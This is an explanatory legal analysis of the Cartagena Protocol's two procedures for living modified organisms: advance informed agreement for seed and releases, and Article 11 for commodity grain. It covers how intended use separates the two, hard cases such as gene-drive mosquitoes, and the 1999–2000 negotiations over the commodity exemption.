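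The company needs no answer from the country that has done nothing if the EU has authorised the maize. If the EU has not, the company may export it only if the importing country's authority has expressly agreed. The EU's assessment partly makes up for the importing country's missing one, although European officials will not have assessed the risk to that country's soils or wild plants.

None of this binds the Brazilian trader, who exports under Brazilian law. The protection a country gets from its declaration may therefore depend on where the grain comes from.

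For seed, the EU chapter *Exports of GMOs to Third Countries* has a simpler rule. An exporter may not make the first shipment until it has followed the procedures the importing country set under Articles 9 and 10 of the Protocol.

### The two procedures side by side

| | Advance informed agreement | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical goods | Seed for sowing, fish for release | Bulk maize or soybeans for food, feed or milling |
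| What starts it | A planned first shipment to a particular country | An approval for domestic use in any Party |
| Who gives notice | The exporting state or the exporter | The government that approved the organism |
| Who receives notice | The importing country's authority | All Parties, through the Clearing-House |
| When | Before the first shipment | Within 15 days of the approval |
| Minimum information | 15 items, including quantity and any known shipping dates | 11 items, none about a shipment |
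| Acknowledgement | Within 90 days | None |
| Must the importing country decide? | Yes, unless it has told the notifier that the shipment may go ahead without further consent | Only if its own law or its declaration commits it to do so |
| Test for its domestic law | Consistent with the Protocol | Consistent with the Protocol's objective |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required under a declaration; otherwise depends on domestic law |
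| Time limit | 270 days from receipt of the notification, with extensions | Under a declaration, at most 270 days, with no stated start or extension; otherwise depends on domestic law |
| Silence | Does not imply consent | Under a declaration, implies neither consent nor refusal unless the country specifies otherwise |
| Scientific uncertainty | Does not prevent a refusal or conditions | Does not prevent a refusal or conditions |
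| EU exporters | Must follow the importing country's procedure first | Must respect its decision or declaration; otherwise may export what the EU has authorised |

### Notifications, decisions and declarations in practice

National reports show how many Parties have used AIA, but not the total number of notifications. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, 42 of 124 Parties in the third round of reports, in 2016, had received a notification or application to release an LMO, and 34 had taken a decision on one. During the reporting period, 86 Parties received none and seven received more than ten.

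Article 11 has no equivalent figure because it does not require notifications to importing countries, but one can count the decisions in the Clearing-House instead. On 30 March 2012, it held 649 records of decisions on LMOs for food, feed or processing and 479 on shipments for release, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. These totals include records from non-Parties, some of which had posted many, so they are a poor guide to how well the Parties comply.

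The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024) provides a better test. The Secretariat compared what 145 Parties had reported with what they had posted to the Clearing-House for the same period. Excluding individual EU member states, because the EU takes these decisions as a whole, 33 Parties reported decisions on domestic use of commodity LMOs. Of these, 19 had no such decisions in the Clearing-House, 11 had postings consistent with their reports, two had posted fewer decisions than they reported, and one had posted more.

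The posting record for AIA decisions was worse. Of 21 Parties that reported approving imports for release, 18 had posted none of the approvals. But poor posting does more harm under Article 11, because the Clearing-House is the only channel the Protocol guarantees for information about grain, apart from written copies for countries that lack access to it. A country that receives an AIA notification learns about the seed directly, even if nothing is posted.

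How much a missing Clearing-House record matters depends on which country did not post it. China reported 52 approvals and had posted none, but they allow only processing, so posting them would probably have given other countries little warning of exports. Uruguay reported approving four modified varieties for commercial use and had also posted no decisions of this kind. If the harvest is exported as feed, an importing country that checks the Clearing-House, as it is expected to under Article 11, would not find Uruguay's approval.

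The comparison is imperfect because the Clearing-House form did not then require governments to distinguish decisions on domestic use from decisions on imports. Some apparent matches may therefore involve the wrong kind of decision. The Secretariat also found that some governments had filed decisions on releases under the wrong heading. It has since changed the form for commodity LMOs. In a later decision, the Parties urged one another to post their laws and decisions "in a timely manner".

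The 2024 review covers decisions under Article 11(1) but does not count the countries that have made declarations under Article 11(6). The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth National Report* gives a rough idea of how many might need to make one. Of the 149 Parties that answered, 64 had all the necessary national measures in place and 69 had some of them. The other 16 had only temporary measures, only drafts, or nothing. These 16 are the most likely candidates for a declaration, if they qualify as developing countries or economies in transition. Some of the 69 may be candidates too, since a country can have rules for field trials but none for imported grain.

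## Intended use as the test that separates the two procedures

Whether a cargo of modified maize falls under advance informed agreement (AIA) or Article 11 depends on the phrase "intentional introduction into the environment" in Article 7(1). The Protocol never defines this phrase. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's text of the Protocol, Article 7(2) adds only that it "does not refer to" organisms intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing.

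### What Article 7 leaves open

Article 7(2) specifies what intentional introduction excludes, but not what it includes. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that it includes field trials, commercial growing, and the deliberate release of modified fish or microbes. They contrast it with contained use, which Article 3 defines as use inside a physical structure, under specific measures that effectively limit the organism's contact with the outside.

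Some uses fit none of these categories. A modified carnation sold as a cut flower is alive, but the buyer neither eats it nor plants it, and a vase does little to contain it. The same goes for a modified ornamental fish in a home aquarium. An importing country could treat these sales as introductions into the environment, since Article 7(2) does not exclude them. An exporter could reply that nobody intends to put the flower or the fish into the environment. If the exporter is right, neither procedure applies.

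The word "intentional" also appears twice in Article 7(1), describing first the movement and then the introduction. Mackenzie and colleagues give the example of an exporter who intends to ship ordinary seed but knows or suspects that it contains a small percentage of modified seed. The exporter intends the shipment, and the farmers will certainly sow the seed. But if "intentional" means that the exporter must specifically intend to move modified organisms, the shipment may not need AIA. Article 7(3), on commodities, omits the first "intentional", but this makes little practical difference because Article 11 requires nothing of the exporter.

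### Whose intention counts

Article 7 does not specify whose intention matters. Mackenzie and colleagues name the exporter, the importer and the Party of import as possibilities.

Suppose a Brazilian trader ships 20,000 tonnes of modified maize as chicken feed. The importer has contracts with feed mills for most of it, but plans to sell 500 tonnes through village shops, where farmers buy grain to sow. The whole cargo falls under Article 11 if the exporter's intention counts, but the 500 tonnes should have gone through advance informed agreement if the importer's does. If the importing state issued a permit for feed only, that would be some evidence of the state's own intention, though a state with no law on grain may have no intention at all.

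The best argument for using the exporter's intention is that Article 8 puts the duty to notify on the exporting side before the shipment leaves, and an exporter can hardly give notice of a plan it doesn't know about. But, as Mackenzie and colleagues point out, the exporter is unlikely to be involved in the final use. The intention that is easiest to establish in time is therefore that of someone with little control over what happens to the maize.

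Relying on the importer's intention would fix this only if the exporter had to ask about it, and the Protocol does not expressly require that. If the state's intention counted instead, a government could declare all modified grain to be intended for introduction, which would make Article 7(2) meaningless.

None of the three readings covers a farmer who buys a sack of feed maize a year after it was imported and decides to plant it. The farmer intentionally introduces the maize into the environment, but nobody intended this when the shipment crossed the border. AIA applies before the movement, so the farmer's decision comes too late to trigger it.

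An exporter may also know that some of its feed maize will end up in fields without wanting it to. In ordinary speech, foreseeing a result is different from intending it, although some legal systems treat a practically certain result as intended. A government that wanted AIA for such a cargo could cite the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a treaty's terms to be read in the light of its object and purpose. The Protocol's purpose is to protect biological diversity, and a maize plant affects that diversity in the same way whether or not the exporter wanted the plant to grow.

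This argument would probably succeed only in an extreme case, for instance if an exporter falsely labelled maize as feed while knowing that most buyers would sow it. If a small share of a real feed cargo ends up in fields, the wording of Article 7(2) contradicts the government's argument, because the cargo as a whole is still intended for feed. The drafters also created a separate procedure for such cargoes even though some delegations had warned that the grain might be released whatever its intended use.

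### No check on the use after arrival

Under Article 18, the shipping documents for commodity grain must state that it is not intended for introduction into the environment. This statement describes the plan at the time of shipment, and the exporting side has no express duty to check that the plan is followed.

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has much more detailed rules on this point. InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), the current text in a database of environmental treaties, sets out what happens when, say, a factory wants to send drums of used solvent abroad for disposal:

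1. The exporting state may not let the drums leave until it has written confirmation that the importing state consents and that a contract exists between the exporter and the disposer. The contract must specify environmentally sound management of the waste.
2. The exporting state must also stop the shipment if it has reason to believe that nobody will manage the waste soundly.
3. A movement document travels with the drums to the point of disposal, and each person who takes charge of them signs it.
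4. The disposer tells the exporter and the exporting state when the drums arrive and, later, when disposal is complete. If the exporting state hears nothing, it or the exporter must notify the importing state.
5. If the parties cannot complete the movement under the contract and find no other sound way to dispose of the drums, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes them back, normally within 90 days.

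Under Article 4(10) of the Basel Convention, the state where the waste arose cannot transfer to the importing state its duty to require sound management. The Cartagena Protocol does nearly the opposite, leaving control after arrival mainly to the importing country's own law.

The Basel Convention also relies partly on intention. It defines wastes as things that people dispose of, intend to dispose of, or must dispose of under national law. But intention is only one of these three ways an object can become waste, and the contract and the disposer's report give officials some means of checking a trader's stated intention.

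The Protocol arguably contains a weaker duty of the same kind. Mackenzie and colleagues point to its objective and to Article 2(2), which requires Parties to ensure that the handling and use of living modified organisms (LMOs) prevents or reduces risks to biological diversity. An exporting state that ignored clear signs of misuse might breach this duty. But the provision is very general, and it does not require a contract with the feed mill or a report confirming that the maize was fed to chickens.

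The difference is partly practical. Waste usually goes to one disposer, who can report on it, while traders may divide a cargo of maize among hundreds of buyers. Collecting a report from each buyer would be expensive, and a false one would be hard to detect. This reason is weaker when a cargo goes straight from the port to a single mill, where a report would cost little.

### How some national laws define release

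Mackenzie and colleagues compare the Protocol's phrase with definitions in national laws, which tend to use the word "release". Several of these definitions depend on the organism's physical surroundings, either in addition to anyone's intention or instead of it.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) defines deliberate release as any intentional introduction for which "no specific containment measures are used" to limit the organism's contact with people and the environment. The definition keeps the word "intentional", but it also depends on whether containment measures are used, which an inspector can check.

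For commodity grain, however, the EU relies on a separate concept, placing on the market, which means making a product available to others, whether or not they pay. The directive's preamble counts imports and bulk agricultural commodities as placing on the market, so an EU official can require authorisation for feed maize without deciding whether it is "released". The directive does not apply to carriage by road, rail, water or air.

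Norway takes a much broader approach. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993), in the ministry's translation of the 2005 version, defines deliberate release as any production or use that is not contained use. Contained use requires a closed system with physical barriers. The Act lists import, transport and the disposal of waste containing living modified organisms as deliberate release. A shipment of modified maize on its way to a Norwegian feed mill is therefore a deliberate release, even if none of it spills and everyone involved intends all of it to be used as feed.

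This may be less strict in practice than it sounds, because the government may allow import and transport without prior approval if the importer meets conditions such as special packaging and labelling. The Norwegian Ministry of the Environment's *Regulations relating to the labelling, transport, import and export* are meant to simplify transport and import of organisms that already have approval. Norway thus starts with a very broad definition and relaxes the rules for particular activities, whereas the Protocol exempts commodities from AIA at the outset and leaves each country to add its own controls.

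Two other laws that Mackenzie and colleagues quote fall between these. Colombia's 1998 resolution defines release as use outside normal physical confinement, such as a laboratory or greenhouse. Under Australia's Gene Technology Act of 2000, the release must be intentional and into the open environment, but it counts whether or not the grower tries to limit the organism's spread, so planting in a fenced trial plot is still a release.

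### Three possible tests

These definitions suggest three ways to sort shipments of modified organisms: by what the sender intends, by what the organism can do, or by what will probably happen to it. One could sort AI systems the same way.

To apply the intention test, an official reads the contract and the shipping documents. This information is easy to obtain, exists before the ship leaves, and is usually the same whichever country the cargo goes to. But the sender may be wrong or dishonest, and the information becomes less useful each time someone resells the goods.

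Under the **capacity test**, the official asks whether the organism can survive, reproduce or pass on its genes outside a building. Nobody can change the answer by rewriting a document. However, most whole grain would go through AIA because it can grow, leaving only a few goods, such as fruit with no viable seeds, for Article 11. Capacity also depends partly on place, because a tropical fish that could breed in a warm lake would die in a cold one.

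The **outcome test** requires an estimate of how likely the organism is to end up growing or breeding in the open in a particular country. This test is closest to the Protocol's purpose, but it needs the most information. For maize, the likelihood depends on roads, storage, climate and whether farmers plant grain they buy as food, so an official would almost need a risk assessment to decide whether the shipment required one. A country could avoid this with a rough rule, such as counting grain as seed unless a mill at the port will grind it.

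The Protocol uses the intention test to separate AIA from Article 11, but it uses the other two tests, capacity and likelihood, elsewhere. Capacity determines whether something is a living organism, and so whether the Protocol covers it. Likelihood matters in risk assessments under Annex III and in Article 7(4). The Parties can use Article 7(4) to exempt a low-risk organism from AIA, but not to bring a risky commodity into it.

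An organism bound for a laboratory is exempt from AIA only if its contained use there meets the importing country's standards. The exemption for commodities depends on intended use alone, so a cargo of feed maize is exempt even if the lorries carrying it spill kernels along the road.

### The hard cases

The table applies the three tests to some awkward shipments, supposing that each contains modified organisms and that both countries are Parties.

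| Shipment | Sender's intention | Organism's capacity | Probable outcome | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize kernels sold as seed | Sowing | Can grow and shed pollen | Grows in fields | AIA |
| The same kernels sold as feed | Feeding animals | Can grow and shed pollen | Animals eat most; some may grow | Article 11 |
| Ordinary seed with a few modified seeds | Sowing ordinary seed | Can grow and shed pollen | Some modified plants grow | Unclear |
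| Potatoes for eating | Eating | Can grow from the potato itself | People eat most; some may be replanted | Article 11 |
| Cassava roots for eating | Eating | Little, since farmers grow it from stems | People eat them | Article 11 |
| Live fish for eating | Eating | Can breed if fertile and in suitable water | Depends on where buyers keep them | Article 11 |
| Sterile plants for growing | Growing outdoors | Can grow but sets no viable seed | Grows, with little spread by seed | AIA |
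| Mosquitoes for a closed laboratory, later released | Research indoors | Can fly and breed | Enters the environment | Exempt from AIA if the laboratory meets national standards |
| Mosquitoes with a gene drive, for release | Release | Can spread a gene through a wild population | Spreads, perhaps across borders | AIA |

#### Kernels, potatoes and cassava

The two maize shipments are biologically identical, so the capacity test cannot separate them. The outcome test can, but the answer depends on whether it is applied to a single kernel or the whole cargo. A single kernel of feed maize will almost certainly be eaten. A cargo of 10,000 tonnes, however, contains about 30 billion kernels, at roughly 3,000 to the kilogram. If, hypothetically, one in a million grew, there would be 30,000 plants. That is about as many as would grow from a 10 kg bag of trial seed if every kernel sprouted, yet only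 the bag would go through AIA. A very small chance per kernel may therefore not be enough to distinguish the cargo from the seed.

There may still be good reasons to treat them differently. Plants from spilled grain would probably be scattered along roads, where many would die before flowering, whereas a farmer looks after the trial plants. But the trial has a known location, and someone can pull up the plants afterwards.

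Potatoes are a clearer problem for the intention test than maize, because households can plant them without special seed. Someone may buy a sack to eat, find that the last few have sprouted, and put them in the garden. Cassava, the Biosafety Clearing-House's example of a crop with both uses, is an easier case because farmers normally plant pieces of stem. A shipment of roots without stems has little capacity to become a crop, so all three tests support the lighter procedure. Article 7(2) does not distinguish between crops by whether their edible part can be planted, so an importing country that wants this distinction has to put it in its own law.

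#### Fish for eating

Live modified fish for a restaurant are for direct use as food, so the intended-use test puts them under Article 11. This seems reasonable if they are kept in a tank in a city kitchen. But if traders keep them in river cages until market day, some may escape, and an escaped fertile fish can affect the environment more than a kernel of grain spilled on a dry road.

The answer changes if the importer buys young fish and fattens them for a year before selling them. If "direct" use excludes any intermediate use, as Mackenzie and colleagues think, the young fish do not qualify for Article 11. The question is then whether putting them in a fish farm is an "intentional introduction into the environment", a phrase that Article 7(1) uses but the Protocol does not define. Norway's Act treats use in aquaculture facilities as deliberate release unless the authorities have approved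 the facility for contained use.

#### Sterile plants

The intention test can be stricter than the capacity test for sterile plants. A grower who imports sterile modified plants for an open field intends to introduce them into the environment, so the plants need AIA even though they will not produce viable seed. Maize imported as feed does not need AIA, even if it can reproduce.

A sterile plant can still affect insects, soil and neighbouring plants during its life. Some can also persist, since growers can multiply many sterile plants from cuttings. If the importing country is satisfied that the risk is low, it can use the simplified procedure in Article 13.

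#### A laboratory import that someone later releases

Suppose a research institute imports modified mosquitoes for experiments in a closed insectary that meets national standards. The import is exempt from AIA. Three years later, the institute wants to release the mosquitoes' descendants. The release involves no new movement across a border, so AIA does not apply, and any control over it has to come from domestic law.

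According to Mackenzie and colleagues, delegations to the final negotiations raised serious concerns about organisms imported for contained use. An exporter does not have to ensure that the organisms stay contained or that the importing country's containment standards are adequate. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that if later release is possible or likely, the importing country may be justified in requiring advance informed agreement (AIA) before the first import. This is close to a test of outcome rather than intended use, although the Protocol refers only to organisms "destined for contained use".

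The institute could truthfully say that, at the time of import, it intended only laboratory work. But developers often mean to move an organism outdoors eventually. The EU directive's preamble describes a "step by step" principle, under which researchers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, as long as the results of each step justify the next. It also calls field release at the research stage a necessary step in most product development. For a commercial developer, laboratory work may therefore be the first stage of a plan to release the organism, and an official who asks only about the next use would miss that plan.

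### Mosquitoes that carry a gene drive

A gene drive is a genetic element that more offspring inherit than would by chance. According to Lenta.ru's *Разрешено применение генетически модифицированных комаров в качестве оружия* (2016), a Russian news report based on one by Gizmodo, a parent with one altered copy of a gene normally has a 50% chance of passing it on. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR copies itself into the parent's unaltered copy, which raises the chance towards 100%. Researchers hope to use drives to suppress malaria mosquitoes by reducing their fertility. Conservation groups fear that drives could wipe out species or help unwanted ones multiply.

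Some simple arithmetic shows how different this is from an ordinary modified gene. Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a mosquito population that carry the drive. If the insects mate at random, a fraction *p*² of their offspring inherit a drive copy from both parents and a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) inherit one from a single parent. Without a drive, insects with one altered copy pass it on half the time, so the share in the next generation is

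*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

and nothing changes on average. With a perfect drive they always pass it on, and the share becomes

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)².

If the drive starts at 1%, it reaches about 27% after five generations and more than 99% after nine. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs 13 generations to pass 99%. These figures assume that the drive does no harm to its carriers and that no mosquito is resistant, so a real drive that reduces fertility would behave differently. But they show why shipment size, which an AIA notification includes, is a relatively poor guide to how far a drive might spread.

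If a programme imports such mosquitoes to release them, the intention, capacity and outcome tests all require AIA. The tests give different results if a laboratory imports them for closed research. That import is exempt because of its intended use, but a few escaped insects could in principle start an irreversible spread, so the case for a capacity test is strongest here.

Governments have discussed whether gene drives need special treatment. Lenta.ru reported that, at a 2016 conference in Mexico, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity rejected a moratorium that some countries supported and called for caution in field trials and careful risk assessment. *Yerevan Pathway*, a report by the Indian magazine Down To Earth on the Convention's seventeenth conference, lists new decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of living modified organisms, the two topics under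 which governments have dealt with gene drives.

The drive's effect on neighbouring countries is harder to fit into Article 7. If a country approves the import and a programme releases the mosquitoes 20 km from the border with a neighbour, some of them or their descendants will fly across. The neighbour will not have been notified, because nobody proposed to export anything to it. If the programme developed the mosquitoes in the country where it releases them, nobody imported anything, and no country had a right to AIA.

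The neighbour could argue that the crossing is an intentional movement, since the programme's staff expected it and may even have wanted it. Mackenzie and colleagues treat only deliberate movements as exports or imports, and Article 17 covers unintentional ones. A drive that its designers expect to cross a border does not fit well into either category. If Article 17 applies, the releasing country must warn and consult its neighbour when the movement is likely to have significant adverse effects on biological diversity there, but the neighbour gets no right to refuse. A government that believes its mosquitoes will only reduce malaria may conclude that significant harm is unlikely and that it owes no warning.

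## Why negotiators took commodities out of advance informed agreement

Article 7(2), the sentence that exempts commodity grain from advance informed agreement (AIA), dates from February 1999, and delegations argued over the exemption for almost a year before they adopted it. The case for it, put together from what its supporters said during the talks, runs roughly as follows:

1. Traders do not mean commodity grain to enter the environment.
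2. Living modified organisms (LMOs) harm biological diversity by way of the environment.
3. Bulk cargoes mix many modified varieties, so requiring consent for each organism would be unworkable.
4. A lighter procedure is therefore enough for commodities.

By then the delegations had formed five groups. The Miami Group of exporting countries, which included the United States and Canada, defended the exemption. The Like-Minded Group, made up of China and nearly all the developing countries, opposed it. The European Union, the Central and Eastern European countries and the Compromise Group took positions in between. Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed the Compromise Group, and Singapore and New Zealand joined it later. People from all five groups wrote about the talks in a volume edited by Bail, Falkner and Marquard (2002).

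### Whether grain stays out of the environment

According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's record, some developed countries argued at the Cartagena meeting in February 1999 that modified organisms meant for food or feed posed no significant threat to biodiversity. Many developing countries replied that grain could escape by accident or that somebody might plant it. Burgiel (1999), who covered the later talks in Vienna for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reported that the Like-Minded Group's spokesman argued that seed for planting and seed for eating have identical impacts.

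Commodity grain is, almost by definition, not meant for release into the environment. But concluding that it poses no significant threat also requires assuming that few kernels end up there and that those few do little damage.

Garton, Falkner and Tarasofsky, writing after the Parties' third meeting, give the importing countries' best example against the assumption that imported food grain won't be planted. In many developing countries, people may use it as seed in times of crisis. A family that has eaten its own seed after a failed harvest may well plant part of a sack of food aid, and a government facing a famine is unlikely to stop them.

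A supporter of the exemption could answer that the Like-Minded spokesman overstated his case. A planted kernel has the same effect whatever its label, but farmers sow nearly all of a seed cargo, while mills and animals use up most of a feed cargo. The average feed kernel does seem less likely to grow into a plant, but a large enough feed cargo could still produce many plants.

Delegations had no common study to settle the matter. In May 1997, Canada and the United States suggested that the Secretariat report on the scale of trade in modified commodities. The developing countries then asked for four studies, on socio-economic implications and on the effects of modified organisms on animals, fisheries and indigenous farming. The Secretariat prepared none of the five and organised two roundtables instead. None of the proposed studies was specifically about how much imported grain people spill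 or plant.

### Whether all the relevant harm comes through the environment

Few delegations disputed that LMOs harm biodiversity through the environment. Some, mainly from developing countries, objected that human health matters too, and that an allergen can harm someone even if none of the grain sprouts.

The Like-Minded Group also worried about markets. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) lists among the group's demands an early warning system for commodities that would lose their market. Suppose a modified oilseed yields an oil that buyers now get only from coconuts. Coconut growers would lose income even if every modified seed were pressed for oil rather than planted.

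Switzerland had argued early in the talks that the Protocol should deal only with safety and leave socio-economic effects to other forums. This is reasonable for lost markets, since a ministry deciding on a cargo of oilseed can do little for coconut growers in another country. The argument is weaker for food safety, because a country without a biosafety law may also have no one to check modified food. But advance informed agreement would have been a poor remedy, because its risk assessment deals mainly with environmental effects and might not have covered allergens.

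### Whether consent is workable for mixed cargoes

Bulk traders buy maize from many farms and store it together, so a single cargo may contain a dozen modified varieties in unknown proportions. Exporting countries argued that placing onerous obligations on agricultural commodities would be, in the words of Garton and colleagues, "commercially unviable and impracticable". In Vienna, the Miami Group told the other groups that countries could not accept broad obligations on the movement of these goods.

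In a hypothetical case where exporters sell maize containing ten modified varieties to 40 countries, AIA would require 400 notifications, one for each variety in each country. But AIA covers only first movements, so later shipments of the same varieties to those countries would need no new notifications.

Delay is a bigger problem than paperwork. A mixed cargo could leave only when the importing country had agreed to every variety in it. If each of the ten had a 90% chance of approval by harvest, and the decisions were independent, the chance that all ten were approved would be

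0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. A single ministry would decide on all ten, so the decisions would not really be independent, but the example shows how one slow decision could stop a whole shipload.

Exporters could keep the unapproved variety out of the cargo by storing and shipping it separately. The Central and Eastern European group mentioned in Vienna that traders might segregate modified from unmodified grain, and the Compromise Group wanted the talks to cover segregation. But separate silos and barges cost money, and farmers who grow no modified crops might have to pay for some of them.

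The Miami Group's own position weakened the argument that requiring consent for commodities was impractical. According to Burgiel, the group held that national regulatory frameworks were the only effective way to deal with the range of views on commodities. But a national law can also require consent for each variety, which would delay a trader as much as AIA would. It is hard to see why consent would be workable under Mexican law but not under a treaty.

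A better version of the argument is that a treaty should not impose the delay on importing countries that would rather have cheap grain quickly. The Like-Minded Group also answered this by proposing to let an importing country waive AIA for commodities.

Because a waiver was available, the dispute was largely about what would happen in a country that did nothing. The Like-Minded Group wanted such a country to keep its right to be asked before a shipment. Exporters feared that dozens of countries would then be closed to their grain until an official replied. Ministries with few biologists wanted that closure as protection.

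Most commercial trade in modified organisms consisted of food crops for people or animals, as the Multinational Monitor (1999) pointed out, so exempting commodities took most of the existing trade out of advance informed agreement. This explains why the developing countries considered the exemption important. It could still be justified, since a tonne of seed may carry more risk than a tonne of feed.

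### Whether information is enough

Even if AIA were unworkable for bulk grain, a lighter procedure might not protect importing countries well enough. The trade might carry a risk that nobody has a practical way to control.

The lighter procedure began with an informal Canadian paper at Cartagena, which recommended that Parties tell one another when they approved a commodity LMO at home. The Like-Minded Group replied in Vienna that information was not enough, and it wanted any alternative to be as robust as AIA. Burgiel reports that the EU asked what would happen in countries with no approval system. Information about a new maize variety is of limited use to a government that has no procedure for acting on it. Supporters of the lighter procedure relied on training and technical help to build that capacity, but such help may arrive years after the grain shipments begin.

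### Two wordings in February 1999

The working group on the treaty met in Cartagena from 14 to 22 February 1999. It started with a draft containing more than 670 square brackets, which marked wording that delegations had not agreed on. An informal group on commodities could not settle whether advance informed agreement should cover them, so the working group's chair, Veit Koester of Denmark, wrote a compromise text.

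Koester's first version applied advance informed agreement to the first movement of organisms "destined for growth, reproduction and propagation in the environment". This implicitly excluded feed maize, which was not shipped to be grown. The revised version replaced the phrase with "intentional introduction into the environment" and added that this did not refer to organisms intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. That addition became Article 7(2). The Convention's record contains no explanation for the change.

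Both versions depend on the organism's intended use. Under "destined for growth, reproduction and propagation", an exporter of sterile plants could have argued that AIA did not apply because the plants would grow but not reproduce. "Intentional introduction into the environment" covers sterile plants because it refers to where the organism is meant to go, not what it is meant to do. For commodities, the main difference is that the exemption became explicit. Under both versions, a country could still use its own law to require a procedure like AIA for other organisms, including grain.

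The groups responded with different proposals, which the Convention's report reproduces.

The Like-Minded Group wanted advance informed agreement before the first movement of every living modified organism, but would have let the importing country waive it for organisms "destined exclusively for food, feed or for processing". Because of the word "exclusively", the waiver would not have covered all of a feed cargo if the importer planned to sell part of it as seed.

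The Miami Group wanted Koester's article to stay as it was. The EU would have kept it but added a paragraph under which the Parties' first meeting would decide how the AIA articles "shall apply" to commodities. This wording suggests that AIA would apply in some form and that only the details were open. The proposal would also have left the decision to countries that had joined the Protocol, so the United States, which was not a member of the parent Convention, would have had no vote. Exporters would have had to wait at least until September 2003, when the Protocol entered into force, to learn the rules.

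The Like-Minded Group cared enough about commodities that it offered to give up its position on ten other issues in return for its wording on advance informed agreement (AIA). These issues included extending the Protocol to products such as flour and oil, an article on liability for damage, a precautionary approach in risk assessment, and AIA for organisms in closed laboratories. The other groups did not accept the offer.

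Colombia's environment minister Juan Mayr, who was president of the meeting, suspended it at 5 a.m. on 24 February. Ritt Bjerregaard, then the EU's environment commissioner, blamed the United States and its allies. *Biosafety protocol briefing* (2001), by GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops, quotes her complaint that the agreement those countries wanted would have left out agricultural commodities and liberalised trade without properly protecting developing countries. The complaint is only partly fair to the Miami Group's position on commodities, because Koester's text let each country regulate grain under its own law, but it is fair for countries that had no such law.

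### The concept paper in Vienna

The groups met again in Vienna in September 1999. Mayr asked them to agree on concepts before drafting new treaty wording. The Compromise Group handed out a paper that went through the AIA articles one by one and proposed a counterpart for commodities.

In the first draft, governments would announce domestic approvals of "large-scale releases". The Central and Eastern European group wanted the duty to cover commercial activity of any scale. The Compromise Group also proposed that an importing country could base its decision on "legitimate concerns", such as precaution and risk assessment. The Miami Group objected that only risk assessment using sound science should count. A small working group then revised the paper, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Informal Consultations on Biosafety Protocol* (1999), Mayr's summary of the meeting, gives the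 result:

| Step | Under AIA | Alternative for commodities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice | The exporting side notifies the importing country before the first movement | A government tells all Parties about its domestic approvals, within a provisional ten days |
| Replying | The importing country acknowledges the notification | Any Party may ask for more information or help, or refer to its own law |
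| Deciding | The importing country decides | The importing country may decide, on grounds still to be settled |
| Reviewing | The importing country may change its decision | The same, in light of new scientific information |

The paper replaced a message to one country with an announcement to all countries, which could answer but no longer had to. Article 11 still has this structure.

The groups left the words "under this protocol" in brackets after the importing country's right to decide. If the right came from the Protocol, a country with no biosafety law could use it immediately, but if it came only from national law, the country would have to pass one first. The brackets therefore left the EU's question about countries without approval systems open in the text when the meeting ended.

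On the last day, the Like-Minded Group presented a new proposal under which AIA would apply before the first movement of "a specific living modified organism intended for a specific use". A country that had already admitted a modified maize as feed would therefore have received a new notification if somebody wanted to ship the same maize as seed. The proposal waived AIA for medicines and laboratory research, but not for commodities. The group may have dropped the commodity waiver because the commodity procedure was under separate discussion, or because it wanted to bargain from a stronger position. Most groups asked for more time to examine the proposal.

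### The December draft and its 270-day rule

On 21 December 1999, Mayr sent the groups a draft of a separate commodity procedure. Although informal, it became the basis for Article 11. The draft's most contentious provision was a rule of implied consent.

If the draft had become law and Brazil had posted its approval of a modified maize on 18 May 2027, every other Party would have had 90 days, until 16 August, to respond. A country could have declared that the import was subject to its own laws, declared that it would take a decision under the Protocol, or asked for more information or technical help. Exporters could have shipped the maize to any country that had done none of these by 12 February 2028, 270 days after the posting.

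Supporters of such a rule could point out that a country needed only to send a short declaration to remain free to decide. The rule would also have given exporters a date after which they could rely on a market being open, and given ministries a reason to reply.

But the countries least likely to reply were those with the fewest officials and the worst internet access. The rule was also harsher in one respect than the American proposal for implied consent under AIA, in which an exporter would have written to the ministry about a planned shipment. Under Mayr's draft, a country could have consented by failing to notice a general posting.

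### How the rule disappeared

The groups met in Montreal in January 2000 for consultations before the formal session. According to the Convention's record, the Miami Group expressed general satisfaction with Mayr's draft. The Like-Minded Group repeated its demand for a procedure as robust as AIA and its concern about implied consent. The Compromise Group, whose concept paper had started the separate procedure, was best placed to broker a deal, and it also held that a failure to respond should not count as consent.

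On 23 January, a contact group on commodities began work under François Pythoud of Switzerland, who submitted a new draft. The group agreed that a country's decisions on commodity imports had to be based on its own regulatory system, but argued at length about countries that had none. Some delegations wanted the Protocol to include a procedure for them, while others preferred to rely on training and cooperation between exporting and importing countries. Article 11 of the final text includes both, letting such countries declare that they will decide case by case and providing for assistance.

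Delegations must have dropped the 270-day rule between December, when it was in the draft, and 29 January, when they adopted the Protocol without it. The record does not show the exact day. A likely reason for dropping it, besides the objections, is that a general deadline no longer fitted once each country's own law governed the decision. Article 11(6) still sets 270 days as the longest time a declaring country may take to decide.

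The Like-Minded Group had won the argument about implied consent, but the countries it worried about most gained less than one might expect. The table compares how each version would treat a shipment of modified feed maize to a country that has no law on grain and takes no action.

| Version | Position of the country that does nothing |
|---|---|
| Like-Minded Group, February 1999 | Receives a notification, and its silence is not consent |
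| Koester's text, backed by the Miami Group, February 1999 | The cargo may come |
| EU, February 1999 | The cargo may come, unless the Parties' first meeting decides otherwise |
| Mayr's draft, December 1999 | The cargo may come 270 days after the approving country's posting |
| Protocol as adopted, January 2000 | The cargo may come without a waiting period |

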